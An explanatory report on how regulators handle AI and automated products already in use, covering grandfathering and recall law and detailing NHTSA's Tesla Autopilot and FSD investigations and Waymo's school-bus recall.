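# How regulators govern AI products that were on sale before the rules

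## What a new rule can do about products already in use

Governments usually write safety rules with future products in mind. In much of the world, a carmaker needs type approval, an official check of the model, before it can sell a car, and a drug company needs permission before it can sell a drug. But several products that rely on artificial intelligence or automated decisions reached millions of people before any regulator wrote rules for them. They include driver-assistance systems, which steer a car and control its speed while the driver must keep watching the road; chatbots, which answer questions in ordinary language; and ride-hailing apps, which use software rather than a human dispatcher to match riders with drivers and set the price of each trip. Regulators who wanted to act had to decide what to do about products that people were already using.

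### Why rules arrive late

The usual explanation comes from David Collingridge, a British historian of science, who described a "dilemma of control" in 1980. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," Collingridge wrote, as quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018). By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, traces the problem to how benefits and harms are distributed. The benefits of an invention tend to be immediate and to go to identifiable buyers and sellers, while the harms tend to come later and to be spread thinly over many people. Sellers therefore have a stronger reason to launch at once than anyone has to stop them.

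Writers on AI use the term "pacing problem" for the lag that results when innovation outruns the capacity to regulate it, as Currie, Leimeister and colleagues (2025) describe in *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks*. Shen (2026) argues that AI worsens Collingridge's dilemma because developers revise their systems quickly, outsiders cannot see how the systems work, and a single system can spread across many industries.

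Regulators who act late have to deal with people who already depend on the product. Some commuters have given up a car because ride-hailing is cheap, and some drivers have borrowed money to buy one for work, so a ban would hurt both groups. Companies have invested relying on the old law and will fight to protect their investments. The regulator also often knows less than the company. A regulator can learn little from a driver-assistance system's crash count without knowing how many miles people drove with the system on, and the manufacturer holds that number.

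Regulators have often overcome these obstacles. Americans began cleaning up cars only after millions of dirty ones were on the road, and they succeeded partly because the harm came from known pollutants out of the tailpipe. The UCLA article's hard cases also include risks that depend heavily on how people respond to a technology, and technologies with broad, loosely defined capabilities. Much of the danger in driver assistance comes from drivers who stop paying attention, so it belongs to the first group. Chatbots belong to the second, since people use them for everything from homework to medical advice.

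### Four tools

Grandfathering exempts products already on the market from a new rule, either permanently or until they change. A house that predates a building code usually keeps its steep staircase until the owner rebuilds it. A grandfathering rule needs a cut-off date to separate the products it covers from those it exempts. Other rules instead give old products a transition period, after which they must comply too.

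In a recall, a manufacturer must by law tell owners about a safety defect and fix it free of charge. When a batch of airbags is faulty, for example, the carmaker writes to the owners and its dealers replace the airbags. The fix, known as the remedy, may be a new part or new software. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees recalls in the United States. It handled 1,073 in 2024, covering more than 35 million vehicles and items of equipment, according to its *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates*.

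A mandatory retrofit is a legal duty to add a feature to products or services already in use. For example, a law might require landlords to install smoke alarms in flats they already let. Unlike a recall, which requires a defect in a particular product, this duty applies to every flat, including those that have never had a fire.

A market-access condition requires a company to hold a licence or permit, or to register with the authorities (a filing), to enter or stay on a market. A restaurant, for example, must keep its kitchen clean to keep its food licence. Such conditions suit services that a company runs on its own computers, because users have no product to bring in for repair and the regulator can withdraw the company's permission to operate.

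### Past conduct and continued use

Companies often call any rule for products already in use retroactive, a word that covers two kinds of rule. One kind penalizes past conduct that was lawful at the time. For example, a government might fine a carmaker in 2026 for having sold a car in 2022 without a feature that no law then required. Courts are wary of such penalties. The other kind restricts continued sale or use. The government might leave the 2022 sale alone and order that, from 2027, the carmaker may not keep the driver-assistance system switched on in any car that lacks the feature. Courts generally accept these rules, even expensive ones, and they make up most of the measures that regulators have applied to driver assistance, ride-hailing and chatbots.

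Under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), a statute is retroactive if it attaches "new legal consequences to events completed before its enactment". Courts presume that Congress did not intend such an effect unless it said so clearly. A footnote in the judgment explains that a ban on gambling is not retroactive, even though it harms someone who has already begun to build a casino.

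Justice Antonin Scalia made a similar distinction for government agencies in his concurring opinion in *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (U.S. Supreme Court, 1988). He gave the example of a Treasury rule that taxes the future income of trusts, including trusts that people set up when such income was tax-free. He called this effect "secondary" retroactivity and accepted it within limits. A rule that makes a substantial past investment worthless may be "arbitrary" or "capricious", and a court may then strike it down. This gives agencies a legal reason, besides fairness, to grant transition periods.

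European Union law takes nearly the same approach. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Commission v Moravia Gas Storage* (2015) that a new rule does not apply to legal situations that became final under the old law, but does apply to their future effects. The court used this principle against the company A2A, which had to repay state aid. Italy could charge compound interest under a law newer than the aid, because the authorities had not yet recovered the money or even issued a tax assessment when the law took effect.

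Article 104 of the *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023, China Daily's English text) forbids retroactive laws and rules, except for special provisions that better protect the rights and interests of citizens and organisations. Article 91 bars ministries from adding to anyone's obligations without a basis in a law or in a regulation, decision or order of the State Council, China's cabinet. Article 91 matters more for AI, because ministries and agencies write many of the Chinese rules for new technology.

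This argument mostly doesn't apply to recalls, because the duty to fix safety defects already existed when the carmaker sold the car.

### How exemptions keep old products in use

Economists have studied grandfathering most closely in pollution law. *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005) examines rules that set stricter standards for newer cars and factories than for older ones. Lawmakers like these rules because building a filter into a new plant usually costs less than adding one to an old plant, and because it seems unfair to change the rules for someone who has already built. Existing owners can also organise, as California motorists did in the 1960s when they defeated a plan to make them retrofit their cars, while future buyers have no lobby. Established companies also gain when the heaviest costs fall on newcomers.

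A rule for new products can change what people do with old ones. In a hypothetical case, a broken car would sell for $2,000 if repaired and $300 as scrap, so the repair is worth $1,700 to its owner. The garage charges $1,800, so the owner scraps the car. If a new emissions standard had made new cars more expensive, some buyers would have turned to used cars instead, and the repaired car would have sold for $2,200. The repair would then have been worth $1,900, and the old, dirty car would have gone back on the road.

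The same logic applies to machinery. An owner in a competitive industry runs a machine until its yearly maintenance cost rises to equal the net revenue it earns in a year. If a rule raises the price of new machines, firms buy fewer of them until net revenue per machine rises enough to justify the higher price. Maintenance costs then take longer to reach net revenue, so every old machine stays in service longer.

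In 1982 Howard Gruenspecht, the economist after whom this effect is named, calculated its size for the American new-car standards of 1981. According to Stavins, he found that the standards cut new-car sales by 2% to 5% over the first five years. Over the first four years, carbon monoxide emissions were about 1% higher than they would have been without the rule and hydrocarbon emissions up to 2% higher, while nitrogen oxides fell throughout. By the sixth year all three pollutants were down, and by 1990 carbon monoxide was 4.5% and hydrocarbons 15% below the baseline. The later figures are projections. The results suggest that the exemption delayed the benefit by several years without cancelling it.

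Emissions per mile from new American vehicles have fallen by more than 99% since standards began in the 1960s, and the standards caused at least half of the fall, according to *Regulating Untaxable Externalities* (2023) by Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues. But most of the remaining pollution comes from vehicles more than 10 to 15 years old, which are largely exempt. In the paper's model, introducing one round of stricter new-car standards a year earlier was worth $20 billion to $30 billion. Annual registration fees that rose with the damage a vehicle does were worth around $300 billion, mainly because they pushed the oldest cars off the road.

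The effect had longer to build up in coal-fired power stations, which can run for half a century. The American Clean Air Act required costly sulphur controls on new boilers but spared existing ones, an exemption that Huber (2019) calls the most notorious example of over-generous relief. *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025) found that an exempt boiler was 60% less likely to retire in a given year and ran for about 1,150 more hours annually. It put the damage from the extra sulphur dioxide at up to $2.5 billion a year. A 1993 study cited by Stavins also found that regulation had raised the average age of power plants, by more than 22%, but it mostly found no significant link between a plant's age and its emissions.

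The power stations also lost their exemption if their owners made a "major modification". This gave owners a reason to avoid improvements, and *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* contains some evidence that the risk of losing the exemption reduced investment in old plants. Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, conclude that exemptions without significant limits create bad incentives and that fairness does not justify them.

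How far this applies to AI products depends on how long they last. Stavins expects the most trouble where a product has a long life and newer versions are much better than older ones. Cars with driver assistance meet both conditions, but a chatbot meets only the second, because its operator replaces the underlying model for every user at once, often within months. For software, the greater danger is probably the modification trigger, which ends an old system's exemption when the system is changed and so could reward a company for leaving it alone. The EU's AI Act, which exempts some systems by date, carries this risk.

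### How fast a fleet turns over

A rule that covers only products sold after a cut-off date can take years to reach most of those in use. Suppose that 30 million cars with driver assistance are on the road, that manufacturers sell 15 million more each year, and that nobody scraps any. A new rule requires a better system for detecting inattentive drivers, but only in cars sold from now on. After *t* years, the rule covers 15*t* million of the 30 + 15*t* million cars on the road.

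| Years after the rule | Cars under the rule (millions) | Exempt cars in use (millions) | Share of fleet covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 | 0% |
| 1 | 15 | 30 | 33% |
| 2 | 30 | 30 | 50% |
| 4 | 60 | 30 | 67% |

In this example, the number of exempt cars never falls. The share of cars the rule covers rises only because the fleet grows, so if the exempt cars crash as often as before, they cause as many crashes in the fourth year as in the first. That share also depends heavily on sales. At 3 million new cars a year, the rule would cover only 29% of the fleet after four years. In practice, owners scrap old cars, which shrinks the exempt group, though the Gruenspecht effect slows this.

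An over-the-air update, meaning new software that a manufacturer sends to a product remotely, removes most of the wait. If 90% of the 30 million cars installed an update within a month, the rule would reach that share of the existing fleet in that time. The cut-off date in the example would take 18 years to do the same. Ordinary recalls fall between the two, because owners have to visit a workshop. Recall Masters, a company that sells recall data, found that by February 2026 owners had obtained repairs for 50.3% of the vehicles recalled in 2025 (Auto Remarketing, *One automaker accounted for almost half of 2025’s recalled vehicles, report finds*, 2026). Its repair rates for older recalls level off between 75% and 87% (Digital Dealer, *Recalls Were Up in 2025, but So Were Completed Repairs*, 2026). NHTSA officials told the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) that remote updates can resolve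 a growing number of recalls.

If a driving system needs a camera that watches the driver's eyes to be safe, a software update cannot fix a car built without one. The manufacturer can still use software to make the warnings more insistent, confine the system to certain roads, or switch it off. A regulator may therefore have to choose between a weaker fix that reaches everyone quickly, an expensive retrofit that reaches owners one at a time, and the loss of a feature that people paid for. Because a company can also loosen a safeguard overnight with a remote update, the regulator has to keep checking after the remedy has gone out.

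### Reach, speed and effect on harm

Tools this different need to be compared on the same three measures, which are reach, speed and effect on harm. Reach is the share of products in use that a tool covers. Speed is the time from the decision to act until the products change, including any transition period. Effect on harm is whether crashes, injuries or abuses fell because of the tool.

Reach is the easiest to find out, at least for cars. American manufacturers report a completion rate, the percentage of affected vehicles that have had the remedy, for eight quarters after a recall begins. NHTSA's *2025 Annual Recall Completion Rates* notes that the final figure can be higher because recalls do not expire. For chatbots and ride-hailing, regulators more often count licences and registrations, which show how many companies complied but give little indication of how many users noticed a difference.

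A remedy's effect on harm is the hardest to measure. A software update can reach nearly every car within weeks and still leave drivers as inattentive as before. NHTSA can investigate whether a remedy works by opening a recall query, as it did after Tesla recalled two million cars over its Autopilot system. To measure the effect, investigators need crash records from before and after the update, the miles driven in each period, and a way to account for other changes on the roads.

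## The recall of two million Teslas over Autopilot

Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which holds a set speed and slows for the vehicle in front, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. It is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to supervise it at all times. In December 2023, after more than two years of investigation by NHTSA, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles because Autopilot might not do enough to stop drivers from misusing it. Tesla sent the remedy as an over-the-air update, and nine in ten of the cars had it by the first quarterly report. Three years later, NHTSA has not said whether the update worked.

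### A recall without a rule

An American carmaker has to recall vehicles that breach a federal safety standard or have a defect that affects safety, even if no standard covers the defective part. NHTSA reminded Tesla of both duties in an earlier letter, which Teslarati quoted, after the company changed Autopilot through an ordinary software update without filing a recall.

No federal standard covered Level 2 systems. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), which notified NHTSA of the recall, marks the fields for the relevant standards "not reported". NHTSA relied on its general power over defects, and the legal question was whether Autopilot posed an unreasonable risk to safety.

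The alleged defect in Autopilot was in its design, which gave drivers a capable system and did too little to keep them watching the road. Most recalls involve something that breaks or was badly made, such as an airbag that fails to inflate, but Autopilot worked as Tesla had designed it. In its filing, Tesla stressed that the driver is the operator and is responsible for the car's movement at all times. NHTSA accepted that the driver is responsible but held that a manufacturer must also guard against misuse it can foresee. Every Level 2 system relies on a driver to watch the road, so if the driver's inattention excused the manufacturer, a regulator could hardly ever find a defect in how such a system supervises people.

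NHTSA investigates in stages, starting with a preliminary evaluation in which its Office of Defects Investigation collects reports and asks the manufacturer for data. If the evidence supports the concern, the office moves to an engineering analysis, in which it studies the crashes more closely and runs its own tests. The agency has to do this analysis before it can pursue a recall, according to Chakraborty (2026) on the trade site Just Auto. Manufacturers usually agree to a recall at that point. If one refuses, NHTSA can order a recall and defend the order in court.

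NHTSA opened its Autopilot investigation on August 13, 2021, after eleven incidents in which Teslas using Autosteer had encountered emergency vehicles stopped on the road. It upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis in June 2022. Between October 16 and December 4, 2023, NHTSA and Tesla met several times to discuss the agency's tentative conclusions and the software changes Tesla proposed in response. Tesla decided on a recall the next day and filed it on December 12, 28 months after the investigation began.

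Tesla wrote in the filing that it was acting "in the interest of resolving" the investigation while "not concurring with the agency's analysis". NHTSA later wrote that its analysis "aligns with Tesla's conclusion" from that filing. Both statements are defensible, because Tesla conceded that Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" in certain circumstances but never accepted that the crashes proved it.

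NHTSA's defect power let it act on cars that were already on the road, whereas a new standard would normally have applied only to cars built after it took effect. But a standard also contains a test, and NHTSA had none for how attentive a Level 2 system must keep its driver. There was therefore no written requirement against which to measure the remedy Tesla proposed.

### What the investigators found in 956 crashes

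Much of the crash evidence came from NHTSA's Standing General Order, which since 2021 has required companies to report certain crashes in which a driver-assistance or automated driving system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. Before the order, the agency relied largely on complaints, news reports and what manufacturers chose to share.

NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. For 446 of them, from January 2018 to August 2022, investigators studied camera footage, vehicle logs and event data recorders, which store data from the last seconds before a crash. For the other 510, from August 2022 to August 2023, they worked mainly from Tesla's written accounts and had video and logs for only some. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) sorts the crashes as follows.

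| How NHTSA classified the crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Tesla lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | none listed |
| Driver switched off Autosteer by accident while cruise control stayed on | 111 | none listed |
| Full Self-Driving Beta, a more capable Tesla system, was in use | 75 | 1 |
| Other | 37 | none listed |
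| Too little data to judge | 131 | 4 |
| Another vehicle at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Autopilot not fully in use, or crash unrelated | 81 | 7 |
| Total | 956 | 29 |

NHTSA built its case on the 467 crashes in the top three rows, about half of the 956 in total, and set aside the other 489. However, the 131 crashes with too little data could belong in any row.

The frontal crashes killed 14 people and injured 49. To judge whether an attentive driver would have seen the danger in time, investigators measured how long the hazard had been visible in the 109 crashes with enough data. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 where it was visible for ten seconds or more, and for less than two seconds in only eight. A car travelling at 70 miles per hour covers about 155 metres in five seconds.

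Investigators could reconstruct the driver's response in 135 crashes. In 82% of them, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and in 78% the driver steered that late or not at all. In July 2023, a Model Y at highway speed in Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path. NHTSA judged that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it. In March 2023, another Model Y seriously injured a child who was getting off a school bus in North Carolina.

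The most damaging finding for Tesla was that these drivers had met its own requirements for showing they were paying attention. If a driver can pass the checks and still fail to notice a truck for five seconds, the checks do not measure attention well.

NHTSA also compared Autopilot with Level 2 systems from other manufacturers and called Tesla an "industry outlier". When a driver tried to adjust the steering by hand, Autopilot resisted and then switched Autosteer off. Other systems let the driver steer, pausing their lane-keeping and then resuming it automatically. NHTSA thought Tesla's approach discouraged drivers from taking part in the driving. It also objected to the name "Autopilot" because it suggests that the car is in control, whereas competitors used words such as "assist". NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the investigation, described a "critical safety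 gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do.

This evidence supports the claim that Autopilot's safeguards were weak, but it doesn't establish that Autopilot made driving more dangerous overall, because people who drive without assistance also look at their phones and hit trucks. To compare driving with and without Autopilot, NHTSA would have needed crash rates per mile on similar roads. It said it did not base its finding on a simple comparison of crash counts between Tesla and other makers, and relied partly on reviewing the circumstances of each crash. It did not need a crash rate to answer the legal question of whether the design left an unreasonable risk.

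### The five parts of the remedy

NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, divides the remedy into five parts, each aimed at a particular problem.

| Problem | Change | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers cancel Autosteer without noticing | One pull of the control, instead of two, starts both features, and overriding the steering cancels both | Off by default in cars already on the road; the driver can turn it on and off |
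| Drivers can use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks near traffic controls, such as traffic lights | Autopilot still works there |
| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot starts | Closer monitoring just after the driver switches it on | Tesla later changed its sensitivity |
| Drivers stop paying attention during the trip | One-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns, depending on whether a cabin camera is available | Applies only after repeated lapses |
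| Alerts are small and easy to miss | Larger text, placed higher on the screen | Model 3 and Model Y only |

The single-pull setting was optional. Under the older setting, a driver who turned the wheel firmly enough would cancel Autosteer but leave cruise control running. The car kept its speed, and a driver who hadn't noticed that it had stopped steering would drift out of the lane. NHTSA studied 55 such crashes in detail, and in 43 of them the car crashed less than five seconds after the driver overrode the steering. With the single-pull setting, overriding the steering also cancels cruise control, and the car slows enough for the driver to notice.

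Tesla left this setting off in cars that were already on the road when they received the remedy, and owners had to find it in a menu. The setting looks like a sensible fix for a category of 111 crashes, but NHTSA's testers found that a driver could change it while driving. The agency asked Tesla how many cars had the setting on each week since the recall, and why it was not on by default.

None of the five parts dealt directly with the 145 crashes on slippery roads. Outside the recall, Tesla had released one update to reduce crashes from hydroplaning, in which a film of water lifts the tyres off the road, and another for crashes at high speed in turn-only lanes. NHTSA had raised these problems with Tesla before the recall, and asked why the company had left the fixes out. Unlike a recall, an ordinary update does not oblige the manufacturer to notify owners or report how many cars have the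 fix.

The remedy also did not restrict Autosteer to the roads it was designed for. In its filing, Tesla describes the feature as intended for controlled-access highways, which have ramps and no cross traffic, when it is not working with the company's city-street system. The Warrenton crash happened on a rural highway with cross traffic. A geographical limit would have been blunter than extra warnings and would have taken away a function owners were used to, but it would not have depended on drivers responding to alerts.

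Phil Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who studies the safety of automated driving, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried "the least possible remedy to see what they could get away with". He warned that other carmakers would copy Tesla unless NHTSA responded forcefully. His claim about Tesla's motive is hard to test, but the remedy's weaknesses are documented, and Tesla disputed the defect, so it had little reason to do more than NHTSA insisted on.

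### Two million cars in a few months

Tesla filed the recall on December 12, 2023, and began sending the update to certain cars on or shortly after that day. It had been installing the software in new cars on the production line since December 7. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), Tesla had remedied 1,821,966 cars, or 89.7% of the recalled cars, by the first report, for January to March 2024. The share rose to 97.6% by the third quarter of 2024 and to 98.8%, or 2,007,492 cars, by the end of 2025.

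That is well above the level at which repair rates for ordinary recalls usually stop rising. Some of the remaining 23,728 Teslas probably no longer exist, because the recall goes back to cars built in 2012 and Tesla's reports list none as scrapped, stolen or exported.

NHTSA's investigation, which began with eleven crashes, took 28 months to produce a recall. Tesla then updated most of the cars in less than four months. Remote updates shorten the repair but not the time a regulator needs to gather evidence and win an argument with the manufacturer, so most of the delay now comes at that stage.

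The completion figures also count cars that received the software, and a car with the single-pull setting switched off counts as fully remedied.

### Whether crashes fell

On April 25, 2024, the day it closed the original investigation, NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ24009) into the remedy's effectiveness. It had already found 20 crashes in cars with the update installed, according to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). Nine were frontal, six involved a loss of traction and five followed an accidental override, so all three types of crash had continued. The reports listed no injuries or deaths.

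NHTSA's test centre also tried the updated software with the cabin camera covered and found no difference from the old version in when the sequence of warnings began. The test was preliminary and examined only this condition, but the condition matters because an inattentive driver can easily cover the lens, and some of the recalled cars have no cabin camera.

Twenty crashes in four and a half months is four or five a month. In the year to August 2023, NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of the same three types, or 18 a month. The two rates are not comparable, so they don't establish that crashes fell by three-quarters. The later figure comes from a preliminary search and covers only cars that had the remedy when they crashed, and few cars had it at first. Tesla's separate hydroplaning update may also explain part of any improvement. Some crashes from the later period had probably not yet come to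 light.

Calculating a crash rate takes a complete count of crashes as well as the mileage, and Tesla's count has gaps. Its cars report crashes over a mobile connection, which fails if there is no signal or the impact breaks the antenna. Tesla also mostly receives this data only when a crash sets off an airbag, a seat-belt tensioner or a similar explosive device. NHTSA calculated that only 18% of crashes reported to police involve an airbag going off, and it found crashes with Autopilot on that Tesla's systems had never registered. If the remedy prevented mostly minor collisions, Tesla's data would show little improvement. If it made severe collisions milder, so that fewer airbags went off, the data would show fewer crashes even if just as many had happened.

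Tesla has the mileage data. In its May 2024 letter, NHTSA asked for miles driven with and without Autopilot, monthly from January 2021 to the recall and weekly afterwards, with separate totals for cars with and without the remedy. Both groups of cars were on the road during the roll-out, so comparing them would be fairer than comparing different years. The groups might still differ, because Tesla sent the update to some cars before others, depending partly on their hardware, and owners who install updates promptly may also drive more carefully.

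The remedy could also change how much people use Autopilot. If stricter warnings annoyed drivers into using it for half as many miles, crashes with Autopilot on would fall by half even if each mile was as risky as before. The remedy would look successful if judged by those crashes alone, but drivers would also have some crashes while steering for themselves. Nobody has the comparison of risk with and without Autopilot that would show whether the roads had become safer.

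Late crash reports make recent months look safer than they were. By October 2025, NHTSA had opened an audit of Tesla's compliance with the Standing General Order. The agency had found numerous reports submitted several months or more after the crashes, according to its *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025). An apparent fall in crashes between last year and last month may therefore disappear as later reports arrive.

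Outsiders have less information than the agency, because companies can redact much of what they report. In one case, a Tesla crossed a median on Route 55 in New Jersey and killed a man. Tesla reported that its driver assistance had been on but redacted the details, according to *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026). *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes further deaths and the same problem with redacted federal records. Such cases can't show whether fatal crashes have become rarer since the recall.

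By early December 2026, NHTSA had published no decision on RQ24009, its check on the recall remedy. The query had been open for more than 31 months, longer than the investigation that led to the recall. In November 2026, NHTSA also opened a recall query into Waymo's school-bus software fix, CBT News reported.

### Unexpected braking: a fix without a recall

NHTSA handled another Tesla problem without a recall. From late 2021, owners complained that their cars braked for no apparent reason while cruise control, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving was on. Typically the car lost 10 to 20 miles per hour within one to three seconds on a fast road, often in sunshine with shadows on the surface. The driver would press the accelerator and carry on. Some of Tesla's data correlated with its switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone.

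NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of unexpected braking in February 2022, when it had more than 300 complaints. Tesla released software updates that February and March to reduce the braking. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) lists 45 reported incidents for 2024, 19 for 2025 and three for the first half of 2026, among 695,000 cars. Neither NHTSA nor Tesla had identified any crashes. NHTSA closed the evaluation on June 29, 2026, citing the "low demonstrated hazard to drivers", but said the closure was not a finding that no defect existed.

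The updates may well have worked, but the timing of the complaints casts some doubt on that. On May 4, 2022, weeks after the second update, NHTSA (2022) told Tesla that it had 758 complaints, more than twice as many as when the case opened. If the updates had fixed the problem at once, one would expect few new complaints. Publicity can explain the surge, since owners who read about the investigation could report braking that had happened months before. NHTSA observed that complaints rose around public events, including a Tesla recall, the opening of the case and news coverage.

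Complaints can also fall because publicity fades. By 2024 the story was old, and owners who had already complained, or who had learned to press the accelerator, had little reason to write to a federal agency. Some owners may have stopped using cruise control or sold the car. Tesla also kept changing its software after March 2022, so a later update could have caused the drop. Fading attention probably doesn't explain all of a fall from hundreds of complaints to three, but a complaint count cannot separate these causes. Records of sudden braking per mile from the cars themselves could separate them.

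NHTSA's decision to close the case without a recall is easier to defend when judged by the harm involved. The agency found that the braking did not move cars out of their lanes or bring the vehicle behind close enough to cause a collision. In April 2026 it similarly closed an investigation of nearly 2.6 million Teslas over a feature that lets owners move a parked car with a phone. That feature was linked to about 100 crashes, mostly minor and at low speed, and no injuries, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). By contrast, NHTSA pressed for a recall over Autopilot, which was linked to 14 deaths.

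### Full Self-Driving in poor visibility

A larger investigation centred on the same cameras is still open. Despite its name, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that the driver must supervise. It is more capable than Autopilot and also steers on city streets. In October 2024 NHTSA began a preliminary evaluation of how FSD copes with glare, fog and airborne dust. On March 18, 2026 it moved to an engineering analysis (EA26002) covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and six more incidents for the agency to examine.

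When Tesla began to drop radar in 2021, it added software meant to detect when the cameras' view was poor and to warn the driver. NHTSA is concerned that this software fails. In the crashes it reviewed, the system either did not detect that its view had deteriorated or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses included further crashes in which FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. This problem differs from the one in the Autopilot recall, where drivers missed hazards they could have seen and better attention checks might have helped. A driver who looks up at each prompt could still be relying on FSD without knowing that glare has obscured the cameras' view.

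Tesla reported the fatal crash of November 28, 2023, under the Standing General Order on June 27, 2024, seven months later. It began work on an improved version of the warning software the next day. Tesla told NHTSA that the improved version might have affected only three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time. When NHTSA opened the engineering analysis, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it, information that a recall would have produced.

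The nine crashes may also be an undercount. Tesla described limits in how it labels and stores data that prevented it from uniformly identifying every crash with FSD on, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting in some periods. The public also cannot check much of the evidence. In 2025, Tesla requested confidential treatment for one entire response, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

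On July 2, 2026, NHTSA demanded Tesla's monthly mileage since July 2024 for each mode of driving, including FSD, Autopilot and manual (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). It also asked about an internal Tesla document, "Radar Saves Us", which it considered relevant to the company's understanding of the limits of cameras. NHTSA has not published the document, and its contents may be less dramatic than its title suggests. Tesla was to reply by August 12, but on August 6 NHTSA extended the deadline for some of the answers (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). NHTSA is separately investigating 58 incidents in which cars using FSD broke traffic laws, for example by running red lights.

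An engineering analysis allows NHTSA to seek a recall but does not commit it to one. A recall remedy would be harder to design than the one for Autopilot. Tesla could update the software to recognise glare sooner, warn drivers earlier, slow the car or disable FSD in bad conditions, but a software update cannot add radar. If NHTSA concludes that cameras alone are inadequate in fog or low sun, it will have to decide whether a warning is enough or whether FSD must shut off whenever visibility is poor.

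## Driverless taxis: Waymo's recalls and Cruise's lost permit

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs robotaxis, which are taxis with no driver, in 15 American cities. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was its main rival until late 2023. Both companies owned every car in their fleets, so they didn't have to wait for customers to install updates. Waymo sent a school-bus fix to all its affected cars within two weeks, but some of its cars kept passing stopped buses. Cruise lost its California permits in a single day and never carried passengers in driverless cars again.

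### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a hinged stop sign on the side of the bus. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached such a bus from a side street, stopped, and then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA learned of the incident from a media report and opened an investigation on October 17. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and the agency thought similar earlier incidents were likely, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

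In its recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the problem to a software release that it had installed widely by mid-September. Its cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus could classify itself as an obstruction and drive on to get out of the way. Waymo reported 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions.

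On October 30 a Waymo safety committee decided to release a correction before the next scheduled update. The company installed it on every affected car between November 5 and November 17, a month after NHTSA opened its investigation. Tesla had taken 28 months to reach the same point with Autopilot, and some owners' cars still did not get the update.

Waymo filed the recall, for 3,067 vehicles, on December 10. Every car already had the remedy and there were no outside owners to notify, so the filing did not affect how the cars operated. But it put a description of the defect and remedy on the public record, which allowed NHTSA to open a recall query later.

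### Violations after the fix

Austin's school district, which has cameras on all 519 of its buses, kept reporting violations. In a November 20 memo, its lawyer listed five since November 5, when Waymo had told the district that its updates were in place, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026). Some of those cars may still have been running the old software, since the roll-out lasted until November 17, but school officials pointed to at least three violations after it ended (The Washington Times, 2025). By mid-January the district's total had reached 24.

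In December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test, but two or three more violations followed. The district had already demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon. Waymo refused. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reported that the company said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers at stopping for buses. The district could issue $300 tickets but had issued no permit that it could withdraw. The 20 citations it had issued by December 5 would have cost Waymo $6,000.

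Waymo may have been right about human drivers, who are bad at stopping for school buses. Austin's cameras still catch a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year. A fair comparison would need the number of times Waymo's cars and other cars each encountered a stopped school bus.

On the morning of January 12, 2026, a Waymo car with the remedy illegally passed a school bus that was picking up students in Austin. The car had stopped for the bus, and its software sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. There was no crash. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the incident. It is a preliminary report by the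 National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers.

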